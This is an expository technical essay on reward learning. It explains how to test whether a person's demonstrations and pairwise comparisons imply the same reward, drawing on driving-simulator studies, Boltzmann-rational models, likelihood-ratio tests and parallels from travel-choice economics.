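# Conflict between feedback types as evidence of a misspecified human model

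## Demonstrations, comparisons and the model that links them to a reward

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. It is hard to write the objective of a robot or a self-driving car by hand, because speed, comfort and safety trade off against one another in ways that few people can put into numbers, and small errors in those numbers can lead to behaviour nobody wanted. The system therefore estimates the objective from feedback. Two especially common kinds are demonstrations, in which the person does the task, and comparisons, in which the person watches two behaviours and says which is better. The two sometimes imply different objectives, even though they come from the same person with, presumably, the same wishes.

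### A driver and a passenger

A participant in a simulator study drove along an expressway, changed lanes around a slowing car and merged back. In a later session, they rode as a passenger in an autonomous car that replayed their own driving, and remarked, without meaning it as praise, that the car had given "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, presented at a human–robot interaction conference, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had fifteen students each drive a 9.6-mile simulated track. In a later session, the students rode through parts of the track in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and a disguised replay of their own. They rated each ride on a seven-point scale for how much they would want it for everyday use. Nine of the fifteen gave their top rating to a style other than their own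 on at least one task. On average, the students preferred more defensive driving than their own (p = .0121), although on the lane-change task they preferred less defensive driving. On each task, 80 to 93% favoured the ride they thought was closest to their own driving, but 46 to 67% misidentified which ride was theirs.

Fifteen students rating four rides in a simulator without motion is thin evidence. Their ratings are also not pairwise comparisons, though rating one ride above another implies a preference between the two. Later studies also found a mismatch between how people drive and how they want to be driven, but its direction varies. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator that moves, and its 32 participants gave a passive style 8.34 out of ten for satisfaction and a replay of their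 own driving 6.96. The paper also reports that earlier experiments disagree on whether people like their own style best. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) tested 24 people and found that more than a quarter preferred a car more cautious than themselves and more than a fifth preferred a more aggressive one. An engineer therefore can't correct the mismatch with a fixed adjustment, such as making every car drive a little more gently than its owner.

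### Rewards, features and the human model

A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, written as a sequence of states and actions. A feature is a measurable aspect of it: the gap to the car ahead, say, or the speed at an intersection. A reward function is a rule that scores a trajectory by how much the person wants it. In the simplest version, which Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still use, the score is a weighted sum:

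r(ξ) = w₁·Φ₁(ξ) + w₂·Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, each Φ is the total amount of one feature along it, and each w is a weight. The engineer chooses the features and the learner estimates the weights. The reward functions that the learner can consider make up its reward hypothesis space, which here consists of all weighted sums of the chosen features.

Nobody observes the weights. The learner sees only what the person did or answered, and needs a formula for how likely each response would be if a given reward function were the true one. That formula is the human model, also called an observation model. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are exponentially more likely. For a comparison between trajectories A and B it takes the form known as the Bradley–Terry model:

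P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

The number β is the rationality coefficient, and it sets how reliably the person picks the better option. A little algebra shows that only the difference in reward matters, since the probability equals 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))). Suppose ride A really is better than ride B, by one point in one case and by a tenth of a point in another:

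| β | A better by 1 | A better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% |

At β = 0 the person picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the one with the higher reward. The model assumes that even a fairly reliable person gets close calls wrong quite often but rarely makes serious mistakes, so it does not fit someone who regularly errs when a lot is at stake. The formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

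A demonstration needs a longer formula because the person makes many decisions in a row:

P(ξ | r) = product over all steps t of exp(β·Q(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(sₜ, b))

At each step the person is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in that state. Q is the action value, which is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action now and continuing sensibly afterwards. Immediate reward is not enough, because braking early delays the car by a second and looks like a poor choice unless one counts the collision it avoids. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) computes Q as if all later choices were optimal, whereas *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a "soft" version in which the later choices are noisy too. Both versions assume that the demonstrator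 knows how the car will respond, an assumption the comparison formula does not need.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the model's exponential form by assuming that a person settles for a good enough option. If the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε, and nothing else is assumed about them, the most random distribution that fits is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out an older derivation based on perception. The person senses each option's reward plus a random disturbance and chooses the option whose reward seems larger. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Neither derivation allows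 for bias, since the errors in both have no pattern beyond what the rewards produce.

### Both kinds of feedback as choices

Jeon and colleagues' main contribution was to show that the two formulas are instances of one. They describe any piece of feedback by its choice set, meaning the options the person could have chosen from, and by a grounding function, which turns each option into a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories) so that the reward function can score it. The probability of the option c is then

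P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where C is the choice set, ψ the grounding function, and the sum runs over all options c′ in C. In a comparison the choice set holds the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration it holds every trajectory the person could have produced. The grounding function has nothing to do in these two cases, because the options are trajectories already. It earns its place with less obvious feedback. When someone switches a robot off, the choice set is "off" and "do nothing"; "off" stands for the trajectory in which the robot halts where it is, and "do nothing" for the one it was about to complete.

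For demonstrations, this version has the person choose a whole trajectory at once, whereas the formula above has them choose an action at every step. Ghosal and colleagues prefer the step-by-step form because, when the world is partly random, people react to what happens and cannot select a complete trajectory in advance. The whole-trajectory formula is also generally not usable as it stands because the set of all possible trajectories is huge or infinite, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out.

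The framework is still in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, and the training of language models has the same structure. Zeng and colleagues explain that a written example answer is a choice over all possible responses, while a preference label is a choice between two. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the framework, which is that nobody observes the choice set of a demonstration, so the engineer may get it wrong.

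### Multiplying the evidence

There are good reasons to collect both demonstrations and comparisons. In a small simulated environment, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards more than five comparisons did, since each demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down more, because they can rank trajectories that no competent demonstrator would produce. Ghosal and colleagues add that when people act very noisily, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even at the same β.

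To combine them, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, a probability for each reward function before any feedback, and multiplies in the likelihood of every observation:

P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(demonstrations | r) × P(comparisons | r)

The result is the posterior. Jeon and colleagues give each piece of feedback its own rationality value, β, which makes sense because steering through traffic is harder than answering a question about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) goes further and gives two batches of demonstrations different rationality values, on the grounds that people attend to different things in each, but keeps a single reward for both. Baur and colleagues use the same product with neural networks in place of weighted sums. They see it as an advantage that no engineer has to decide by hand how much each feedback type should count.

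That is true only as long as the β values are right. Suppose a learner has just two candidate rewards and starts undecided between them. Under "room", leaving a wide gap is worth one point more than squeezing in, and under "pace" it is worth one point less. The driver squeezes into a small gap and later, as a passenger, prefers the ride with the wide gap. With β = 2 for both responses, each candidate gives one of them a probability of 0.88 and the other 0.12. The products are equal, so the learner remains undecided. If the learner lowers β to 0.5 for the demonstration alone, the probability of "room" rises to 82%. If it lowers β for the comparison alone, "pace" gets the 82%. The responses are the same in both cases, so the assumed reliabilities determine which reward the learner favors. The posterior doesn't reveal the disagreement either, because its probabilities always add up to one, however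 badly every candidate explains the data.

Multiplying the likelihoods requires three assumptions. First, a single reward function in the learner's hypothesis space underlies all the feedback. Second, the likelihoods are correct, including their choice sets and β. Third, the responses are independent given the reward, so once the reward is known, the demonstration carries no further information about how the person will answer a comparison. The third assumption is easy to violate. In pilot runs of the driving study, some participants recognised their own driving from the quirks of the simulator's brakes and steering. Their ratings could then have reflected their memory of the drive as well as what they wanted from a ride, so Basu and colleagues changed the scenery, adjusted the controls and smoothed the replays.

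### Three explanations of a conflict

The joint fit is the single reward function that best explains all the feedback types together. The feedback types conflict when the joint fit is worse than separate fits to each type by more than chance would explain. The conflict may come from noise, a wrong human model or missing features, and any of these could explain the driver who preferred another style.

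If the conflict is only noise, the human model is right and the person made errors of the kind it predicts. For example, their attention drifted during the lane change, or two rides were so alike that the rating was nearly random. Fixing this may only require a better value of β for each feedback type. One reward function in the hypothesis space is correct, and the learner will find it with enough feedback, provided it gives the less reliable type less weight.

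When the human model is wrong, people's responses depart systematically from the assumed formula. Several participants struggled with the simulator's brakes and steering, and a driver who misjudges the brakes at every junction errs in the same direction each time. The ratings have a similar problem because they show the best of four rides, not the ride the person would have liked most. The learner may be able to represent the correct reward, but more feedback will only make the learner more confident in a wrong one until somebody changes the formula. Jeon and colleagues warn that such a learner can end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

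A feature is missing when the person cares about something the reward function does not include. Basu and colleagues report that a few participants judged the rides by aspects of driving that the study did not measure. They also cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. If being in control changes what a person wants, the driver and the passenger appear to the learner to have different rewards, and the assumption of one shared reward fails. Adding a feature for who is driving may allow a single reward function to cover both. Without that feature, no setting of the weights is correct, and the learner's estimate is a compromise that depends on how much feedback of each kind it received.

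## Testing whether one reward can explain both kinds of feedback

An engineer has to establish that a person's demonstrations and comparisons conflict before asking why they do. In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a desk. The quick route passes over a laptop, and the careful route goes around it. The person takes the careful route in 2 of 10 demonstrations but prefers it in 9 of 10 comparisons between recordings of the two routes.

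### Why one kind of feedback rarely exposes a wrong model

Let d be the reward of the careful route minus the reward of the quick one. If these two trajectories are the person's only options, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the careful route a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)) in both demonstrations and comparisons. A learner with only the demonstrations sets this probability to 0.2, which gives β·d = −1.39, and infers that the person prefers the quick route. A learner with only the comparisons sets it to 0.9, which gives β·d = +2.20, and infers that the person prefers the careful route. Both fits are perfect, so neither learner's data gives any evidence that its human model is wrong.

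Larger problems have the same weakness if the reward function can give every action in every state its own value. Suppose the person takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), for whatever reason, and never rules out any action entirely. Now define the reward

r(s, a) = [ln π(a|s) − ln π(a*|s)] / β

where a* is the person's most frequent action in that state. The most frequent action earns 0 and no other action earns more. The best achievable total from any state is therefore 0, and the action value Q equals the immediate reward. With these values, the step-by-step formula for demonstrations returns exactly the probabilities that the person showed. A driver who misjudges the brakes and stops late at every junction comes out as a driver who wants to stop late. Since this works for any behaviour at all, a good fit to the demonstrations is no evidence that the human model is right.

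A reward function with only a handful of features may be too inflexible to fit even one type of feedback. Comparisons alone can also contradict the model. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time must prefer A to C 88% of the time. No reward function fits someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But these checks only catch answers that are inconsistent with each other. If a person always underrates one trajectory by the same amount, say because the recording makes it look slower than it is, their answers can still be consistent with each other.

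Adding a second type of feedback helps because the learner can use it to test a prediction based on the first. The demonstrations give an estimate of −1.39 for β·d. If the same reward and the same β also explain the comparisons, the person should prefer the careful route in about 2 of 10 comparisons, but they preferred it in 9.

### Which differences between rewards count

The two learned reward functions can assign very different numbers and still represent the same preferences, so comparing the numbers directly is not a reliable way to find a conflict.

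The simplest reason is scale, since a smaller β can offset larger rewards.

A less obvious reason is potential shaping. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, with h = 0 in states where the task is over, and change the reward of every step from s to s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and h is 10 when the cup is beside the laptop and 0 everywhere else. The step that brings the cup beside the laptop gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. The next step, which takes it away again, loses 10, but this is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the total for the route doesn't change. But anyone reading the new reward function step by step would think the person badly wanted the cup next to the laptop. In general, shaping changes the total of every complete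 trajectory by −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it never changes which of two trajectories from the same start is better, or by how much.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what each type of feedback leaves undetermined. They assume that the human model is correct, that β is known and that the data are unlimited. (Separate theorems deal with how far a wrong human model distorts the reward.) Leaving aside steps that can never occur, their main results are these:

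| Feedback | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping in which h is the same for all starting states |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories without any errors | The same shaping as for noisy comparisons, the scale, and possibly more |

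A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how large the difference in reward is, while error-free answers show only its sign. Skalse and colleagues note that inferring the size this way depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form.

The table implies that a reward learned from comparisons of clips and a reward learned from demonstrations may differ in their raw numbers at every step without conflicting. Clips can be as short as a single step, so comparing them determines the reward of each step, which demonstrations can never do.

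The comparison should use only quantities that both types of feedback determine. For complete trajectories with a common start, these are differences in total reward, up to a single positive scale factor. If actions have partly random outcomes, the engineer should average the totals over those outcomes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the engineer can compare ratios of weights, such as how many seconds of delay the person would accept to keep the cup ten centimetres further from the laptop. Shaping can leave even these ratios undetermined. A feature such as "progress towards the far side of the desk" has the same total on every route between the same two points, at least without discounting, so any weight on it fits the data equally well. The safest quantities to compare are the predicted choices, because they are what the person's responses can contradict.

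Both types of feedback should also come from the same environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's likely outcomes differ between two environments, demonstrations from the first put essentially no limit on that action's reward in the second. Their proof requires a reward that can depend on the outcome as well as the action. An apparent conflict between demonstrations in a simulator and comparisons of a real robot's movements could come entirely from differences between the simulator and the robot's real environment.

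The same paper treats a second type of feedback as a way to reduce ambiguity, and notes as a drawback that most types leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined within one environment. This overlap helps with detecting conflict, because two types that determined entirely different aspects of the reward could never contradict each other.

### Fitting, pooling and predicting

The test itself takes four steps:

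1. Fit each type alone. Find the reward function and β that make the demonstrations most probable, then do the same for the comparisons. Record the two log-likelihoods, ℓ_D and ℓ_C, and check how well each fit predicts feedback of its own type that the learner has not seen.
2. Fit both types jointly with a single reward function. Do this once with one β for everything and once with a separate β for each type, neither of them negative.
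3. Compare the likelihoods by computing LR = 2·(ℓ_D + ℓ_C − ℓ_joint) for each joint fit.
4. Take the reward learned from the demonstrations and predict the comparisons with it. Then go the other way.

LR is the likelihood-ratio statistic. It can't be negative, since separate fits have at least as much freedom as a joint one. Fitting one reward to two noisy samples inevitably loses some fit, so the test is whether the loss is larger than chance would produce. If one reward underlies both types of feedback, LR usually follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters in the separate fits.

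That approximation fails for small samples, for fits in which β ends up at 0, and for neural networks, where the number of parameters means little. In these cases, the engineer can simulate many sets of demonstrations and comparisons from the joint fit, repeat both kinds of fitting on each, and see how often LR is at least as large as it was for the real person. This is slow with a big network but requires no theory about how LR is distributed.

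Fitting a reward to one type of feedback and using it to predict the other shows the direction of the failure, which LR does not. The benchmarks are chance and how well each type predicts new feedback of its own kind, because we shouldn't expect demonstrations to predict comparisons better than other comparisons do. If the transferred reward ranks the options correctly but is too confident, the problem is probably β. If it does worse than chance, it has the ranking backwards, and no positive β will fix that.

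### The two routes, tested

For the robot arm, the fits come out as follows:

| Fit | Careful route in demonstrations | Careful route in comparisons | Log-likelihood | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 20% | 90% | −8.25 | |
| Joint, one β | 55% | 55% | −13.76 | 11.0 |
| Joint, a β for each type | 50% | 90% | −10.18 | 3.85 |

With one β, the joint fit has to predict the same percentage for both types, and the best-fitting value is the overall average, 11 of 20. The statistic of 11.0 has one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives 0.005. On this evidence, the hypothesis looks false.

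But the hypothesis also requires the person to be equally reliable when moving the arm and when judging a recording. A person might take the careful route in 60 of 100 demonstrations and prefer it in 90 of 100 comparisons. Both types of feedback favour the careful route, but the LR with one β is 25, far worse than 11.0. If β is about five times as large for the comparisons, the same reward fits these data perfectly. Rejecting a shared β is therefore not enough to reject a shared reward.

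Giving each feedback type its own β lowers the LR for the original numbers to 3.85. If the careful route really is better, no β of 0 or more can make the person choose it less than half the time. The model therefore comes closest to 2 in 10 at β = 0, which treats the demonstrations as coin flips. The usual table gives a p-value of 0.05 for this LR, but it doesn't apply here because β is at the edge of its range and there are only ten demonstrations.

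An exact calculation covers two cases, because under a single reward the careful route is either at least as good as the quick one or worse. If it is at least as good, the person took it in at most 2 of 10 demonstrations by bad luck, which has a probability of at most 56/1024, or 0.055. If it is worse, the person preferred it in at least 9 of 10 comparisons by luck, which has a probability of at most 11/1024, or 0.011. The engineer must reject both cases to reject a single reward, so the result of the test is the larger probability, 0.055, which is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Someone could still maintain that the person wants the careful route and that the demonstrations are nearly worthless as evidence.

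More data of the same kind would make that hard to maintain. With 4 careful routes in 20 demonstrations and 18 careful choices in 20 comparisons, the probability falls to 0.006. Collecting ten extra demonstrations is little work compared with a week of redesigning a reward model, so it is usually the sensible response to a borderline result.

Cross-prediction and the exact test locate the problem in the same place. The reward inferred from the comparisons favours the careful route, so it matches only 2 of the 10 demonstrations. The reward inferred from the demonstrations favours the quick route and matches only 1 of the 10 comparisons. Flipping a coin would match about 5 in either case. Lowering β moves the predictions back towards chance but never past it. We can't tell from these results whether the person finds the careful route hard to steer or cares about something the reward model omits.

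### A precedent in travel and shopping

Economists who study travel and shopping faced this problem decades before roboticists did. They have records of what people chose, called revealed preferences, and survey answers about hypothetical options, called stated preferences. The parallel with demonstrations and comparisons is close but not exact, because travellers don't take the train to teach someone else what they prefer.

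Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test in 1993. Hensher, Louviere and Swait explain its logic in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (1999). Utility, the economists' counterpart of reward, is a weighted sum of attributes plus a random component. A scale that shrinks as the random component grows corresponds to β. Researchers cannot separate this scale from the weights with one data source, but with two they can estimate the ratio of the scales. Tastes are the same in both sources if one set of estimated weights is a positive multiple of the other.

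For example, weights of (1, 2) in the market and (3, 6) in the survey pass because the survey answers are only more consistent, while weights of (1, 2) and (3, 1) fail because they aren't proportional. An analyst can plot one set against the other and look for a straight line through the origin, but Hensher and colleagues regard the plot as only a diagnostic aid because it ignores sampling error. For the formal test, they fit each source separately, fit both together with proportional weights, and compute the same LR as above. With K shared attributes, the separate fits have 2K parameters and the joint fit has K + 1, so the chi-squared distribution has K − 1 degrees of freedom.

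The robot arm was an awkward case because two routes give only one contrast, so K is 1 and no degrees of freedom remain. Any two numbers are proportional, so only their signs can conflict. Varying several features independently would give a sharper test, for instance with routes that differ in length, height above the desk and distance from the laptop. Hensher and colleagues point out that each added attribute makes proportionality harder to satisfy.

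They report more than a dozen applications of the test, with few serious rejections. In one from 1994, Morikawa combined actual choices between train and car in the Netherlands with graded paired comparisons of the same two options. The weights were proportional, and the scale in the survey was 0.27 times that in the market, so the standard deviation of the random component was about 3.7 times as large in the survey. The two datasets would have appeared to conflict if a reward learner had assumed equal β.

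The record is encouraging, but the people who report it also developed the method, and tests on small samples can easily fail to reject a false hypothesis. Results are more mixed when the same people provide both kinds of data. Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000) collected choices and ratings of yoghurt from one group of consumers, and the two kinds of data gave significantly different but strongly correlated estimates. With enough data, even a small departure from proportionality becomes statistically significant, so the size of the disagreement matters as much as the p-value. An engineer should ask how often the two rewards would lead to different behaviour.

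A rejection does not identify its cause. Hensher and colleagues list different utilities, choice sets and decision rules as possible reasons. They also leave certain constants out of the test. These constants give each option a fixed bonus or penalty that absorbs the average effect of everything the model omits, and they may legitimately differ between a survey and a market. A reward learner that also leaves them out of the test should still check them, because a missing feature may show up there first.

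Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, checked how reliable this popular test is. For each scenario, they simulated 1,000 data sets from buyers with known tastes, each containing 1,000 purchases and 1,500 survey answers, and ran the test at the 10% level. When tastes were the same in purchases and survey answers and the data had no flaws, the test rejected equality 11% of the time, close to the expected 10%.

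In another scenario they let an unrecorded attribute, such as a car's styling, raise both its price and its appeal. This made buyers look less sensitive to price than they were, which inflated the apparent value of everything else. They also made the survey respondents exaggerate the value of the other attribute by about the same amount. Both estimates were wrong, but because the test only checks whether they agree, it rejected equality only 12% of the time. The same could happen to a robot. If the person can't see the laptop clearly, both when moving the arm and when watching the recording, both types of feedback will undervalue distance from it and may still pass the test.

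The test can also raise false alarms. When all 1,000 purchases came from a single set of cars, it rejected the hypothesis of equal tastes 81% of the time even though tastes were the same. The unrecorded styling of those cars affected every purchase in the same way, so the purchases were not independent, as the formula assumes. More purchases from the same set would not have helped, but Helveston and colleagues found that the false alarm rate fell to about 10% as the number of different sets grew.

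This is a problem for the robot arm p-values, because all twenty responses concern the same two routes. If the careful route requires an awkward twist of the wrist, the twist affects every demonstration. The calculation may show convincingly that the person responds differently to this pair of routes when demonstrating than when comparing, but it can't show that they value distance from laptops differently. Ten demonstrations on ten different desks would be better evidence than ten on the same desk.

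A joint fit can also mislead because the more informative source dominates it. In one simulation by Helveston and colleagues, increasing the survey from 750 answers to 3,000 raised the survey's portion of the information about a shared weight from 41% to 81%, and the joint estimate moved towards the survey's. A joint fit to 20 demonstrations and 2,000 comparisons may have a high total likelihood but predict the demonstrations badly, so engineers need to report the likelihood for each type separately. If the test fails, they can also free one weight at a time, keeping the rest shared, to find which features have different weights for the two types.

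### Looking for a reward that satisfies every constraint

Likelihoods depend on a human model, which may itself be misspecified, so another approach uses inequalities instead of probabilities. Jeon and colleagues show that as β goes to infinity, each response becomes a constraint on the reward. Choosing A over B in a comparison requires r(A) ≥ r(B). A demonstration requires the chosen trajectory to score at least as high as every other trajectory in the choice set. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible reward set.

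When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a single comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. In Jeon and colleagues' example grid world, comparing a path across a rug with a path around it rules out all the weights that make crossing the rug good. The comparison doesn't constrain the value of reaching the goal, because both paths end there. The two types of feedback conflict if no reward fits both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

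Requiring a reward to satisfy every constraint is far too strict. In the robot arm example, nine comparisons require the careful route to be at least as good as the other and the tenth requires the opposite, so the only rewards that satisfy all ten value both routes equally. The constraints need some slack so that one slip of attention doesn't wipe out the evidence from the other nine answers.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows demonstrations to be suboptimal. It sets a limit ε on how far each demonstrator's average reward may fall short of the best possible. A reward function is feasible for a demonstrator if it keeps the shortfall within that limit, and jointly feasible if it is feasible for every demonstrator. Each limit is a linear constraint, so a standard solver can find the set of jointly feasible reward functions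 in small problems.

The method is meant to recover a good reward from several imperfect people, assuming that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. Using it to detect conflict means testing that assumption. If the intersection is empty, either some ε was too small or the demonstrators share no reward.

Demonstrations alone, however, can never produce an empty intersection. A reward that gives every action the same value makes all behaviour equally good, so every demonstrator's shortfall is zero. Kim and colleagues treat such rewards as a problem, and one of their remedies is to add comparisons with a margin, which require one demonstrator to outperform another by at least a stated amount. A constant reward fails that requirement, so with these comparisons the intersection can be empty and the test can detect a conflict.

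In the robot arm example, let the rewards of the two routes be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale, and let Δ be the advantage of the careful route. A person who takes the quick route 80% of the time earns 0.8 × Δ less than the best possible reward on average. If ε is 0.1, the demonstrations limit Δ to at most 0.125. If the engineer also takes the nine answers out of ten to mean that Δ is at least 0.2, no reward fits both kinds of feedback. Raising ε to 0.2 raises the limit on Δ to 0.25, which removes the conflict. The smallest ε that removes it is 0.16.

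Whether the intersection is empty therefore depends on two numbers that the engineer has chosen. Raising ε has a similar effect to lowering β in the likelihood version, and a large enough ε can accommodate any behavior. It is more informative to report the smallest ε at which the sets meet and then ask whether a person could plausibly perform that badly. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar approach when the right limits are unknown, starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while tracking how badly the best reward violates the constraints.

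The advantage of intersecting feasible sets over combining likelihoods is that repeating the same feedback does not change the result. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which one good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and many poor ones always take the worse. With enough poor demonstrators, a joint likelihood with fixed β values favours the worse action. The feasible set stays the same, because the poor demonstrators have a loose ε and rule nothing out. Kim and colleagues also simulated a grid with twenty shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Going from one demonstrator to twenty reduced their method's error from 0.389 to 0.043, but the likelihood method's error only from 0.564 to 0.550. All the simulated demonstrators shared one true reward, so the simulation is evidence that intersecting sets can recover a reward, but it did not test how reliably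 an empty set reveals a conflict.

The likelihood test is the better starting point when a person's responses are noisy but plentiful, because it accounts for chance. Feasible sets are more useful when the responses are few but carefully collected, or when the engineer trusts a rough limit on the person's competence more than any formula for their errors.

### What each pattern suggests

The interpretations below are provisional inferences from how the tests work. They suggest where to look first, and further evidence may overturn any of them.

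| Pattern | First reading |
|---|---|
| The joint fit with one β is about as good as the separate fits | There is no detectable conflict, though both types may be wrong in the same way or the sample may be too small. |
| Both types favour the same trajectories, and the joint fit works only with a different β for each | The person is more reliable in one type than in the other. Keep one reward and estimate β for each type. |
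| Neither type's own best fit predicts new feedback of that type | Both types are very noisy, or both fits share a fault such as a missing feature. A joint test means little until the separate fits improve. |
| One type predicts new feedback of its own kind well and the other does not | The type that fits poorly is noisier, or its human model is wrong. |
| Both separate fits are good, but they point opposite ways and each predicts the other type worse than chance | Noise of the assumed kind is unlikely to be the cause. The human model is wrong for at least one type, or the person cares about something that the reward model omits and that differs between doing the task and judging it. |

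## Checking whether the disagreement is only noise

The tests did not rule out noise in the robot arm example. The person took the careful route in 2 of 10 demonstrations but preferred it in 9 of 10 comparisons. They might want the careful route but be very bad at steering the arm along it. If they steered so badly that either route was equally likely, they would take the careful route in two or fewer of ten demonstrations with a probability of 0.055. Noise is worth checking first because correcting β is the easiest fix.

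### Why noise differs, and what it cannot do

There is no general rule for whether demonstrations or comparisons are more reliable, so an engineer has to measure the noise in each. Demonstrations may be noisier because they require planning and a long run of control inputs, often under time pressure, and one slip changes what every later input has to do. A comparison requires only one answer, but the two recordings may look almost alike, attention fades after dozens of pairs, and a careless answer has no consequences for the person. In Morikawa's data on trains and cars, answers to hypothetical questions were noisier than choices on real journeys.

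Boltzmann noise changes how strong a preference looks, but not its direction. For the person who took the careful route in 60 of 100 demonstrations and preferred it in 90 of 100 comparisons, a learner that assumes the same β for both feedback types gets two estimates of the route's advantage. The estimates differ more than fivefold, but both favour the careful route.

This holds for single trajectories but not for groups of them. Suppose there is one careful route and nine slightly different quick ones, each scoring one point lower. At β = 1, the careful route is the most likely single choice, but the person takes it only 23% of the time because the probabilities of the nine quick routes add up. An engineer who treats "careful" and "quick" as two options would see an apparent preference for quick routes, even though noise alone produced it. Giving the learner the full list of routes fixes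 this.

### Calibrating β with a known reward

Ordinary feedback cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, so Ghosal and colleagues use a calibration phase. For each feedback type, they give the person a reward function that the learner already knows, ask the person to give feedback as if that reward function were their own, and choose the β that makes the responses most probable.

For the robot arm, the engineer could tell the person that the careful route scores one point more than the quick one, then collect ten new demonstrations and ten new comparisons. If the person takes the careful route 7 times and picks it 9 times, the estimates of β are ln(7/3) = 0.85 for demonstrations and ln(9/1) = 2.20 for comparisons. The person's original comparisons also came out 9 to 1, so their real preference seems about as strong as the imposed one. Their original demonstrations should then have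 contained about 7 careful routes, but they contained 2. If the 70% rate were exact, the probability of 2 or fewer would be 0.0016. Because that rate is estimated from only ten demonstrations, a one-sided Fisher's exact test is fairer, and it gives 0.035. This evidence is not overwhelming, but it makes it much harder to argue that the original demonstrations were coin flips.

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration in a simulated ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, where the reward depends on the colours the agent crosses on its way to a goal. The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards. It was calibrated on five responses under each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. When the simulated person was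 very noisy, the calibrated learner did much better than one with β fixed at 1, and nearly as well as one that was given the true β.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

The simulations also showed that assuming too high a β raised regret sharply, while assuming too low a β barely raised it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions.

Proposition 3 carries most of the weight. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by a gap g, the probability of that pick under the true reward is at most exp(−β·g), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. For a comparison in which the true difference is one point, the numbers are:

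| Assumed β | Probability of a correct answer under the true reward | Probability of a wrong answer under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A correct answer is never strong evidence against the true reward, because the true reward gives it a probability between 50% and 100% whatever β the learner assumes. The evidence from a wrong answer grows without limit as the assumed β increases. At β = 10, one wrong answer leaves the true reward about 22,000 times less probable than an equally large reward in the wrong direction.

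Proposition 2 describes how the assumed β affects the learner's confidence. At an assumed β of 0, the learner ignores the feedback and keeps its prior, and as β goes to infinity, it keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was the best available. Overestimating β therefore makes the learner confident in the wrong rewards.

According to Proposition 1, if the person is perfect, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β, so underestimating β does no harm. But the proof shows only that the true reward ranks the chosen option first. Another reward may rank the same option first by a wider margin and so make the choice more probable. The table supports the more modest claim that a low β weakens the evidence from correct answers but doesn't reverse it.

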